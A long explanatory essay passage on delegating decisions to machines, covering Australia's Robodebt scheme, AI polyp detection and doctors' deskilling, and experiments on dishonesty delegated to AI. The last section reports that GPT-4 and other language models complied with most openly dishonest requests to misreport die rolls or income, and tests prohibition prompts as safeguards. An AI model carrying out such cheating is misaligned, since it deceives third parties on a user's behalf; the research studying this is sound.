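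Averaging gives the right answer if a person earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, because the system would then have spread the income over only the 13 fortnights she worked. But employers only had to tell the tax office which financial year the income was from. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the department's data for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that stable earnings were especially unlikely for students, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. When he noticed the problem in 2017, he thought officials couldn't possibly have used averaging this way, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

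The method could also miss real overpayments. If a recipient earned A$2,000 in one fortnight on benefit, hid it, and earned nothing else all year, averaging would turn it into about A$77 a fortnight. That is below the A$100 threshold in the example, so the system would calculate no debt.

### Who had to prove what

Before the scheme, the department had to establish that a person owed money. Afterwards it could rely on an income average that didn't prove a debt, because it had made the recipient responsible for showing that the average was wrong. Neither change would have helped the department much without the other. If officers had still needed proof of a debt, most of the averages would have been useless, and if recipients hadn't had to respond, the department would have had no excuse for acting on them.

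It was also much harder for recipients than for the department to get the evidence. The department could legally require employers to hand over pay records, but recipients could only ask for them. The scheme initially went back about five years, while the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

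Many people never knew they had anything to disprove. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials had reason to expect that most people would not respond. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

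Replying wasn't always safer. If someone logged on and truthfully confirmed that her employer had paid her A$26,000 that year, the system could still average the figure and charge her, and nothing on the screen warned her of this. The notices also didn't explain how the department had calculated a debt. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* argues that this made it very difficult for people to tell whether a debt was wrong, let alone challenge it.

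### Five years of legal warnings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The February 2015 briefing to ministers therefore said the proposal would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, authorised officials to develop it further. By 3 March, the version for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and that the way the department assessed income would not change. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

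The errors became public over Christmas 2016, when newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts, families under severe strain and the suicide of a young man. In February 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked at the Department of Human Services, emailed the department's head, who she feared was being misled. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, she wrote that there had been "a very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts.

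The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was by then examining the scheme. Social Services gave him a new in-house opinion that officials could use averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for the earlier advice, senior officials wrongly claimed that Human Services had since changed the proposal to let people correct the figures, a step it had always included. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

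People could also appeal to a tribunal, if they could work out what had happened. Its members set aside a number of debts because an average alone couldn't prove what someone had earned. The department recalculated those debts but kept using averages for everyone else. An appeal against these decisions might have produced a ruling that bound the department, but it didn't appeal. The tribunal didn't publish the decisions, so few outsiders could see the pattern. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that the averaging was not permissible, and officials left it as a draft. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case.

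A second challenge succeeded. The system calculated that Deanna Amato owed A$2,754 by averaging her income for the 2012 financial year over 26 fortnights. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which brought her case, the department sent its letters to her old address and seized her tax refund before she knew of any debt. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser in such cases, advised that averaged tax data couldn't establish a debt without evidence that the person's earnings were steady. In November the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure were all unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. The court made its orders by consent, so the government never had to defend averaging at a full trial.

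The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that the settlement covered some 648,000 people and consisted of interest on the money taken and legal costs. Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved* records that Justice Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" when he approved the settlement in June 2021.

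The claimants then reopened the case, using evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered about what officials had known. They now alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, and Justice Beach approved the settlement in June 2026 (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Robodebt was meant to save money, but even before this settlement the Royal Commission had put the scheme's net cost at A$565 million, a figure cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

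### What happened to the officials

Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She did not find it credible that anyone closely involved in 2015 had believed the proposal no longer used averaging, or no longer needed new legislation for some other reason. In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

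That body at first declined to investigate, arguing in June 2024 that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and couldn't impose any penalty, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. It began an investigation in April 2025, led by a deputy because the commissioner had a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it published findings of serious corrupt conduct against two people. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

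The NACC found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, took this as clearing him of misleading cabinet.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to face a criminal trial. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to refer them to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court couldn't hear key admissions they had made to the commission's investigators. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that an anti-corruption body can force people to answer questions they could refuse elsewhere, but in return prosecutors can't use the answers against them. Australians therefore have an unusually full explanation of what officials did, which is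 half of accountability, but few consequences have followed. A separate inquiry found in September 2024 that Renée Leon, who headed Human Services from 2017 to 2020, had breached the Public Service Act 13 times, but she had left the department more than four years earlier.

### Whether the computer matters

Robodebt leaves no responsibility gap, because people made the decisions that caused the harm. They chose the averaging rule, hid it from cabinet and ignored the lawyers. The computer only applied the rule, dividing annual incomes by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, attributes the failure to people misjudging what the machine could do. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) distinguishes the scheme from systems that learn from data and behave unpredictably.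 Blaming the software would be the scapegoating that Nissenbaum warned about.

The manual version of 2015 supports this objection. The staff who handled those cases also raised debts from tax data when people didn't respond. So a person in the process was no protection if she was told to apply the same rule.

But automation increased the damage the rule could do. When an officer had to work through every file, the department could afford to review only about 20,000 a year, so it picked those most likely to show a real overpayment. The shortage of staff was an unintended safeguard. Once an extra case cost almost nothing, the department could pursue hundreds of thousands of cases where an overpayment was less likely. The Royal Commission thought that the earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money owed for those years. As the department moved on to weaker cases, more of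 the people it pursued would have owed little or nothing.

The speed of the expansion mattered too. The scheme covered about 1,000 people in the last part of its limited release, then grew to 20,000 notices a week before anyone had properly evaluated the trials or tested the screens on users. By the time newspapers had collected enough cases to show what was wrong, tens of thousands of people had debts. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries, which used up part of the savings.

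Most importantly, Robodebt did not require anyone to look at a case as a whole. The tax office had annual totals, the department had fortnightly declarations, the employer had pay records, and the recipient knew when she had worked. The old procedure made one officer responsible for bringing these together. When Amato did not reply, an officer with her file could have checked the figure by asking her employer for the dates and amounts. Under Robodebt, the first official to examine a case properly was often a tribunal member, after the recipient already had a debt.

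The Royal Commission gave automation part of the blame. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes its conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. That seems right if the human element means an officer with the time and power to get better evidence. An officer who only pressed a button to approve each average would have made the scheme slower and more expensive while catching few of its mistakes.

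### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials did look at individual cases, yet over more than a decade the tax authority wrongly treated as fraudsters tens of thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefit. It often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error. From 2013 it used a program that had learned from past cases to give applications a risk score. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores, whereas in Australia the computer itself calculated what a person owed. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the official who received a high-scoring file did not learn why the program had flagged it.

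This resembles what Australian officers did before 2015, when a computer also picked the files. But an Australian officer knew what the mismatch was and could resolve it by finding out when the person had worked. A Dutch official with an unexplained score had nothing specific to resolve, and may have just looked harder until he found a fault. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Bill Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician, contrasted this with Australia, where no minister had lost a job over Robodebt. The contrast is weakened by the fact that the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker, won the election two months later and led the next government.

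### Reform since 2023

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people affected should have a clear way to get a decision reviewed, departments should explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. Other recommendations dealt with the concealment, including one that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should go to cabinet with the proposal. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, fully or in principle. This committed it to very little on automated decisions, because the Royal Commission had only asked it to "consider" a framework and an audit body. iTnews' *Gov considers automated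 decision-making laws* reports that the government agreed to consider them.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission noted in 2026 that the government had made the changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, and considered these sufficient to prevent the same kind of corrupt conduct. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, however, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the wider, structural causes of such schemes.

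The framework for automated decisions has taken longer. Public consultation on it ended in January 2025, and by November 2026 the Attorney-General's Department had not announced when it would publish a draft, according to the Vietnamese news report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (Tin Tức). In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill. It would require agencies to tell people when a decision is automated, explain its basis and let them ask for a review. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in early November.

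That month the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research institute, warned in its report *Computer Says No* that the government risked repeating Robodebt. The report's main example, according to Tin Tức, was the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines how much home care an older person receives. The institute found that the tool regularly underestimates what people need. A human assessor takes part in each case, but the rules don't allow them to correct the result.

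## Colonoscopy with AI and the skills of doctors

Unlike Australia's home-care assessors, a doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy can overrule it at any time. But after some months of using it, she may no longer notice what it misses.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the patient's large intestine, then draws it back slowly while watching the lining on a screen. She looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes those she finds. Doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas in a single examination, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some never appear on the screen because of the shape of the bowel, and others appear but the doctor doesn't recognise them.

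Detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining of the colon. It can only help with growths that appear on the screen. The doctor decides whether each marked spot is a polyp and what to do about it. In principle she has handed over very little, but if she stops searching the screen herself and waits for boxes, she has delegated the search.

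Doctors used the adenoma detection rate as a standard for colonoscopy before the software existed. It is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, and patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. International guidelines set a minimum of 25%, and American doctors now have a target of 35%.

Colonoscopy is an unusually good test of deskilling because its standard, the adenoma detection rate, predates the AI, as a test of Lanier's claim would need. Pathologists also examine the tissue that doctors remove, so a doctor can't raise her rate by calling harmless growths adenomas. The rate is crude, though, because an examination that finds one tiny adenoma counts the same as one that finds five large ones.

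### The fall in detection in Poland

In late 2021 four Polish centres installed detection software as part of a randomised trial. The equipment turned the software on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided examinations from about three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

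The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%) afterwards. After adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma (the number of examinations that found one divided by the number that didn't) were 0.69 times what they had been, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before, so the growths they missed were probably mostly small.

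A comment published with the study called it the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). But the study only compares two periods, and the software was not the only thing that changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 non-screening examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. If the doctors hurried to fit these in, they would have found less, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the lining.

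The patients may have differed too. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. Statistical adjustment can correct for age and sex but not for differences that nobody recorded, and the records gave no reason for the examination for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it isn't clear whether all the later unaided patients had been assigned to that group at random.

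Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The centre with the highest rate at the start, 39.7%, dropped by 12 percentage points, and a centre that has three unusually good months will usually do worse in the next three. Chance can't be the whole explanation, because the centres that started low should then have improved, and they got slightly worse. Without the centre that had the largest fall, the combined rate at the other three went from 24.7% to 20.2%, a smaller drop that could more easily be due to chance.

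### Why detection was also lower with the software

After the installation, the doctors also did 734 examinations with the software on. They found an adenoma in 186 of them (25.3%), a higher rate than without the software in the same months but lower than before the installation.

One explanation is that the doctors searched less carefully once they had the software, even on days when it was off, and that its boxes made up for only about half of the resulting drop in detection. Another is that patients in early 2022 had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors were rushed. Either would lower both rates without any loss of skill. The difference between the aided examinations and the earlier unaided ones may also be due to chance, since the interval for that odds ratio, 0.63 to 1.02, just includes 1, which means no change. Centres that had not yet installed the software would have made a useful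 comparison, because if their rates also fell in early 2022, the software was probably not the cause.

Idan Levy and colleagues had seen a similar pattern at a large Israeli centre, as Gotkine (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence-aided colonoscopy does not increase cancer detection*. They found a lower adenoma detection rate in 1,969 examinations that used the software than in 2,175 from before it arrived. This makes an explanation specific to Poland a little less convincing, although the Israeli study was also a before-and-after comparison.

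Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the fall may have affected earlier research. Randomised trials usually find that the software helps, and Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials with detection rates of 44.7% with it and 36.7% without. But if the doctors in these trials already relied on the software, they may have become worse at examinations without it, which would make the software look more helpful than it is. Zhou considers this argument hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used the software before.

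If the Polish fall is real, inattention is a more likely cause than deskilling in the strict sense. Three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like, and these doctors still did nearly half their examinations without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the software made the doctors less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used it. Inattention should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

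### Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from a Japanese centre where doctors also alternated between working with and without the software, but for three years. The centre had installed the software in half of its examination rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked how the doctors' detection rates changed. In unaided examinations, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others neither improved nor declined.

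An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, but noted that the research team included developers of the software. It also attributed the decline in Poland especially to less experienced doctors, although all 19 were experienced. The study's main weakness is that doctors may improve with experience over three years anyway, so their rates could have risen even if the software had reduced their skill.

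The study also led to a dispute about whether the detection rate still measures how well a doctor prevents cancer. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that the doctors had found more large adenomas and more cancers without the software than with it. They suggested that the boxes draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor could have an excellent detection rate without preventing more cancers, or could even inflate her rate deliberately by seeking out tiny adenomas.

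In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers reported 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it. These cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed software to see them. The researchers thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way nobody had measured. They also gave cancer rates of 1.8% and 0.7%, which make the difference look larger than the counts do. These percentages seem to be shares of the growths found, since 31 is only 1.3% of 2,356 patients. Software that finds many more tiny growths lowers that share even if it misses no cancers. The difference between 31 and 16 still needs an explanation, and the researchers agreed that nobody yet knows whether AI-supported detection prevents cancer.

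*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when doctors lose access to AI software they have been using. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

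The researchers used a different measure, the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national registry already collects it, and it doesn't require a pathologist, because the doctor estimates the size by comparing the polyp with an instrument. The measure includes some dangerous growths that aren't adenomas and excludes the smallest polyps, which matter least. But doctors estimate size differently, and one who overestimates can count a 4-millimetre polyp as 5 millimetres.

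| Share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software, but their rate in the last phase was practically the same as in the first, with an odds ratio of 1.03 after allowing for differences between doctors. Without that adjustment, they seem to have kept part of the gain, mostly because three doctors with low rates did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software and lost nothing significant after its removal.

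For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after the AI was removed was 0.93, without adjustment for differences between patients. Its 95% interval, 0.76 to 1.12, overlaps the Polish interval of 0.53 to 0.89. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

Both results could also be correct. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may fade once doctors stop using it. The adenomas the Polish doctors missed may also have been mainly ones too small to count under the Norwegian measure. The experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software much, since it didn't help them. The Japanese result is harder to reconcile with the Polish one, because the Japanese doctors were still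 using the software too.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and doctors' diagnostic skill up to August 2026. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. His conclusion fits the evidence on colonoscopy. The Polish study is a good reason to measure how well doctors elsewhere perform without AI, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how much skill its own doctors have lost.

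### Doctors who learn with the software

Experienced doctors learned to search for polyps before the software existed, but a trainee who always has it might never learn. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warned that trainees may look for the software's markings instead of for polyps. People have the same concern about programmers.

The most direct evidence suggests the opposite. Orzeszko and colleagues compared six Polish doctors, three trained with the software and three without it, on each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. Those trained with the software found an adenoma in 35.5% of examinations, and the others in 30.3%. The software-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%). Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's many false alarms helped, because trainees who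 had to check each one got into the habit of looking closely.

That is plausible, but despite its 6,000 examinations, the study had only three doctors in each group. The researchers didn't assign the trainees at random, and they cite earlier work in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. The difference may just mean that one group had more talented doctors or better teachers. The less experienced Norwegians had no lasting gain, though they had already done at least 100 colonoscopies when they first used the software. A hospital therefore can't assume either that the software will teach its trainees to search or that it will stop them from learning.

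### Does unaided skill still matter?

What doctors can do without the software might seem unimportant if it were always available and they found more with it than they ever had alone. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of skill is "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on the software to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about each growth. They compare this to using calculators and autopilot, and think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

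This argument depends on patients being better off with the software. In breast screening, there is good evidence that it doesn't leave them worse off. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. It also reduced the reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so finding more cancers at screening did not mean missing others.

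According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI software for colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. For that reason, in 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on its use. Zhou's own hospital tried the software for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it, and didn't keep it.

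Even if the software were always available, doctors would still need much of the old skill. The software can't mark a growth that the camera never reaches, and Levartovsky and Kopylov note that current systems don't warn doctors who have exposed too little of the lining or finished too quickly. They also worry that some doctors may miss sessile lesions if they wait for the software to draw a box around them. Doctors also have to be able to reject false alarms, because removing a harmless growth carries a small risk. A calculator is a poor comparison because it is almost never wrong and its answers are easy to check.

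If a future system reliably found every visible growth, it might be reasonable for doctors to lose the ability to spot the tiniest ones. A hospital would then need to know how often the system is unavailable and what it misses, and keep its doctors skilled enough to handle those cases. It could find out what the system misses only if some doctors could still examine patients well without it.

### What the hospital owes

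A doctor can't easily find out whether her own skill has declined. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in her detection rate from 28% to 22% with the usual statistical test, she would need about 800 unaided examinations before the software arrived and another 800 afterwards, which would take four years at 400 a year. One experienced Norwegian's rate rose from 14% to 28% between the first and last phases and another's fell from 36% to 28%, but chance may explain much of both changes. Only an institution can pool enough examinations to detect a moderate decline soon, so the hospital that installs the software is mainly responsible for looking for one. This is the "background-oversight" that Kuflik thought nobody could give up.

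Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without the software separately. A combined rate could stay at 28% while unaided performance fell, and nobody would know until the software stopped working. Hospitals should start before installation, because they can't measure the earlier standard afterwards. They should also record how long doctors spend inspecting the lining, since without that figure the Polish researchers couldn't tell whether the doctors had hurried. Hospitals should count the large adenomas found as well, to show whether a better detection rate came only from tiny growths.

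Hospitals could also test doctors on recorded examinations in which the adenomas are already known, much as airports test baggage screeners. This would show whether a doctor recognises a growth on the screen, but not how well she moves the camera.

The second proposal from van de Sande and colleagues is regular practice with the software off, which resembles Bainbridge's advice for plant operators. This may not be enough, because the Polish doctors did nearly half their examinations without the software, far more than most hospitals would schedule as practice, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If they had stopped looking as hard, seeing their own results might have helped them more than practice. Zhou's hospital monitors each doctor's detection rates and inspection times, reports them, and takes steps to help those with low rates. If the software helps, patients examined without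 it for practice also get a worse examination. Using a simulator avoids this, and trainees probably need the practice most.

Professional guidance has begun to cover some of this. In its position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends that doctors be competent in standard procedures, learn about the biases that arise when people work with AI, and avoid relying on it too much. It also calls for continuous monitoring of key performance indicators while hospitals bring in AI. Mori also co-wrote the Polish and Norwegian studies. The World Endoscopy Organization issued 10 recommendations in December 2025. ACP Gastroenterology's *Statement offers pragmatic foundation on use of AI in GI endoscopy* (2025) groups them under data and transparency, medical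 liability, and equity and bias, with no heading for keeping up unaided skill.

A hospital also needs a plan for when the software fails. If its audits show that doctors still do well without the software, they can carry on. Otherwise, the hospital could postpone non-urgent examinations or have a nurse or trainee watch the screen as well. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which a second human observer significantly raised the detection rate.

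## The die-roll experiments on honesty and delegation

The Polish doctors may have searched less carefully once they had the software. People can also lower their standards of honesty by handing a task to a machine that will give false answers for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how readily people do this.

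Most of the experiments used a task that behavioural scientists have long used to study lying. A participant sees a die roll, reports a number and earns that many US cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a 6 earned 60. Lying could gain a participant at most 25 cents, but earlier research has linked cheating at this task to fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

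### Rules, examples and goals

In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one of these ways of reporting:

- **Self-report.** The participant typed in each number.
- **Rules.** The participant told the program what to report for each possible roll. To cheat, she had to specify, for example, that a 2 should become a 6.
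- **Examples.** The participant trained the program on one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated, or always 6.
- **A goal.** The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program then altered rolls at random until they added up to the total for that setting, between 35 and 60.

A second experiment, with 801 people, let those in the delegation groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they had.

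| Method | People who used it (first and second experiments) | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 152 and 205 | about 95% |
| Rules | 142 and 104 | about 75% |
| Examples | 150 and 103 | about 50% |
| A goal | 153 and 99 | about 15% |

(The second experiment's figures for delegation cover only those who chose it.)

For the 15% figure, Köbis and colleagues counted only the "maximize accuracy" setting as honest. Anyone who moved the dial one notch away from it counted as a cheat, and anyone who set the dial at random had only a one in seven chance (14%) of looking honest. But people were not setting it at random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of the cheats in this group cheated as much as possible, which is two to three times what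 chance would produce. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of counting cheats.

The 95% figure is probably somewhat high too, because participants saw the die on a screen, and people lie less that way than when they roll a real die in private.

### Why a vague goal makes cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues start from the idea that people turn down profitable lies partly because they don't want to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule turning 2s into 6s can hardly avoid noticing that she is lying, but if she only asks the program for profit, it can produce false reports without her having to specify them.

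Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman would give up 40 cents to avoid feeling like a liar, so she won't lie for 25 cents. If the dial reduces that discomfort to 10 cents' worth, she will take the 25 cents, although she cares about honesty as much as before. In *Tempted to cheat*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares this to telling someone to minimise your tax and then looking the other way.

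A quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules also cheated, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Vagueness therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps delegation by itself creates some distance from the lie, or perhaps it's easier to plan ten lies in advance than to tell them one at a time.

People also seem willing to cheat through a machine even when they know what it will do. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, told some participants exactly which settings produced which behaviour. Participants understood the information, but it didn't reduce cheating. Changing the label "maximize profit" to "maximize cheating" reduced dishonesty substantially, so people were apparently more willing to delegate cheating when the label didn't name it.

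The new label may also have taken away an implied permission, since an experimenter who provides a setting called "maximize profit" seems to be allowing people to use it. This matters for institutions that delegate, because an employee whose pricing software offers only a profit target may reasonably think her employer has approved whatever the software does to reach it.

### Asking people and machines to cheat

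With an LLM, a user can give instructions in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, one set for a person and one for a machine. Participants said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent raters judged that 40% did. Participants did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of people.

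Another 975 people were asked to carry out the instructions and could earn a bonus by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. Even so, they fully complied with only 42% of the openly dishonest requests, such as "please cheat for the maximum", while GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, complied with 93%.

The researchers found the same pattern in a game about tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of it to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26% of the fully dishonest requests and GPT-4 with 61%. In this game, though, people wanted slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%. That difference deserves some caution because the researchers excluded 257 of the 993 people they recruited, whose instructions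 were unusable, mostly because they had misunderstood the task.

An employer who relies on human assistants therefore has an unplanned safeguard, much as the shortage of officers limited the harm Australia's welfare agency could do. If she replaces the assistants with an LLM, she loses that safeguard, even if her own requests are no worse than before. She may also make more requests, because each one costs so little.

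Machines usually leave better records than a conversation with a human assistant does. But Rahwan points out that a record of somebody typing "maximize my profit" doesn't show whether they meant it innocently or as a veiled request to cheat.

People can also get a dishonest result without giving any instructions, by choosing a dishonest agent. In another experiment, participants chose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

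The people on the receiving end don't seem to lower their standards when someone delegates to an LLM. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate different ways of dividing £10 with a stranger. The raters judged offers less appropriate when an LLM made them on somebody's behalf than when the person made the same offers directly. So if someone feels less responsible because an LLM made the offer, others may still blame her at least as much as if she had made it herself.

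### Which safeguards worked

Köbis and colleagues added a warning to the dishonest requests. The warning was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, or a statement that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put it either in the background instructions that a company can give a model, which users don't see, or at the end of the user's message.

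Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests in this test, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Any one of the warnings made GPT-4 refuse most requests. The other three models still complied with most requests unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's message.

A user who wants to cheat won't add that sentence herself. The company providing the software could add it automatically, as the researchers did, but it would need a separate prohibition for every kind of lie users might want. That's feasible for a tax program but much less so for a general-purpose chatbot.

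Other remedies concern the person giving the instructions. In the interview, Nils Köbis recommends limiting vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. He holds users responsible even when a machine carries out the act, but also blames developers who leave out basic safeguards. People could also keep the option of doing the task themselves. In both the die-roll and tax experiments, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do so in future.

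Telling people that they are dealing with AI probably won't make them more honest. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), advice that encouraged lying made people lie more even when they knew that GPT-2, an early language model, had written it. Advice that encouraged honesty had no effect.

### Replications and newer models

Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that it was "well executed" and had high statistical power. The team replicated its own main results, but no independent group seems to have done so yet.

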